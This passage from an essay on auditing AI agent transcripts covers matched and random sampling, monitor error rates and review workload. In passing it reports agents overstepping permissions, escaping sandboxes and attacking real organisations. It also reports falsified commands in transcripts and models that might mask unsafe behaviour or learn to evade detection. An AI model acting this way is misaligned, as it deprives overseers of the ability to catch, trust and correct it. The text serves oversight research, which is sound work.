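A difference in the table still needs testing because it may have another explanation. For example, agents may ask questions mostly on easy tasks. The engineers can check by repeating some of the uneventful runs in a sealed environment, with the task made impossible. Anthropic has added a test of this sort to its pre-release checks, using a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic admits that its earlier audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed.

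The same design works for staff decisions, such as the one OpenAI's on-call staff made on 27 June to let the test continue. Reviewers could take twenty alerts that staff closed without harm in the same months and ask what staff looked at before closing each one. If they did the same things each time as on 27 June, the company has a weak procedure, and blaming the people on duty that day would miss it.

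### Reading a random sample as well

Matched samples start from incidents that somebody has already found. To find others, the company should also read a random sample of runs, say 25 a week. A fault that occurs in one run in 100 would have a 95 percent chance of appearing in the sample within 12 weeks. The sample would seldom include a sandbox escape, so it is useful for finding common problems that nobody has recognised as problems. For example, reviewers could find a missing safeguard if they check whether every safeguard ran, and software can do that check on every run.

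The combined workload is modest. If a reviewer needs 45 minutes per transcript, the 200 uneventful runs in the matched sample take 150 hours, and the random sample takes about 975 hours a year. A weekly interview with one evaluator about one ordinary test adds about 200 hours a year, if each interview takes four hours including preparation and the evaluator's time.

The rare cases need automatic monitoring, which also takes staff time. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports Anthropic's error rates for the automated check that decides whether Claude Code may go ahead with an action. The check wrongly stops 0.4 percent of real traffic and misses 17 percent of actions in which the agent oversteps. If the agent overstepped in one run in 1,000, a monitor with those error rates would catch 830 of those runs in the million, miss 170 and raise about 4,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each,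 staff would need about 800 hours to review all the alarms, true and false. The whole programme then comes to a little more than one full-time job, which weakens Leveson's objection about resources. The transcripts of agents that work for days would take far longer to review, though, and the people who can understand them are also needed on every other safety project.

Privacy limits which transcripts people can read. Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the transcripts behind their study of agent autonomy, so they relied on Claude to classify them. Human reviewers would have to sample mostly from internal runs, which may not resemble what customers do.

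### What the reviews would miss

Comparing runs cannot reveal a danger that all of them share. In OpenAI's hacking test, every agent could install software from the same flawed store. Reviewers using a matched sample from that test would have found the store in every bad run and every uneventful one, and concluded that it made no difference. Hazard analysis can find such a flaw because it doesn't depend on comparison. On a personal blog, sfillingham applies Leveson's approach to AI agents. Its questions, such as what happens if a necessary control comes too late or not at all, would be useful to ask about the uneventful runs too.

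The small number of incidents is another limit. Anthropic has found seven runs in which Claude attacked real organisations. With so few, only a large difference would stand out, such as a feature present in all seven but only a quarter of the comparison runs.

Some runs in the uneventful group may be failures that nobody noticed. A few would barely affect the comparison, and a careful reader may discover one. An agent that hides what it does is a harder problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that an apparent pass may be evidence of deception, because an advanced model might mask unsafe behaviour during testing. Reviewers would have read the falsified commands in the Hugging Face transcripts as ordinary.

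Using AI to read the runs adds to the problem. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to verify the oversight. People should therefore read some of the runs that the automated reader has passed, and the random sample already includes such runs.

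Training can also make this evidence less reliable. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less visibly, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. A company may cause this by training its model on every fault its reviewers find. OpenAI reports that improving on tests derived from real failures led to safer behaviour in use, so giving up such training would be a mistake. But a company could keep some review findings out of training and use them only to evaluate the model. It could also compare transcripts with records that the agents cannot alter, such as network traffic logged on a separate machine.
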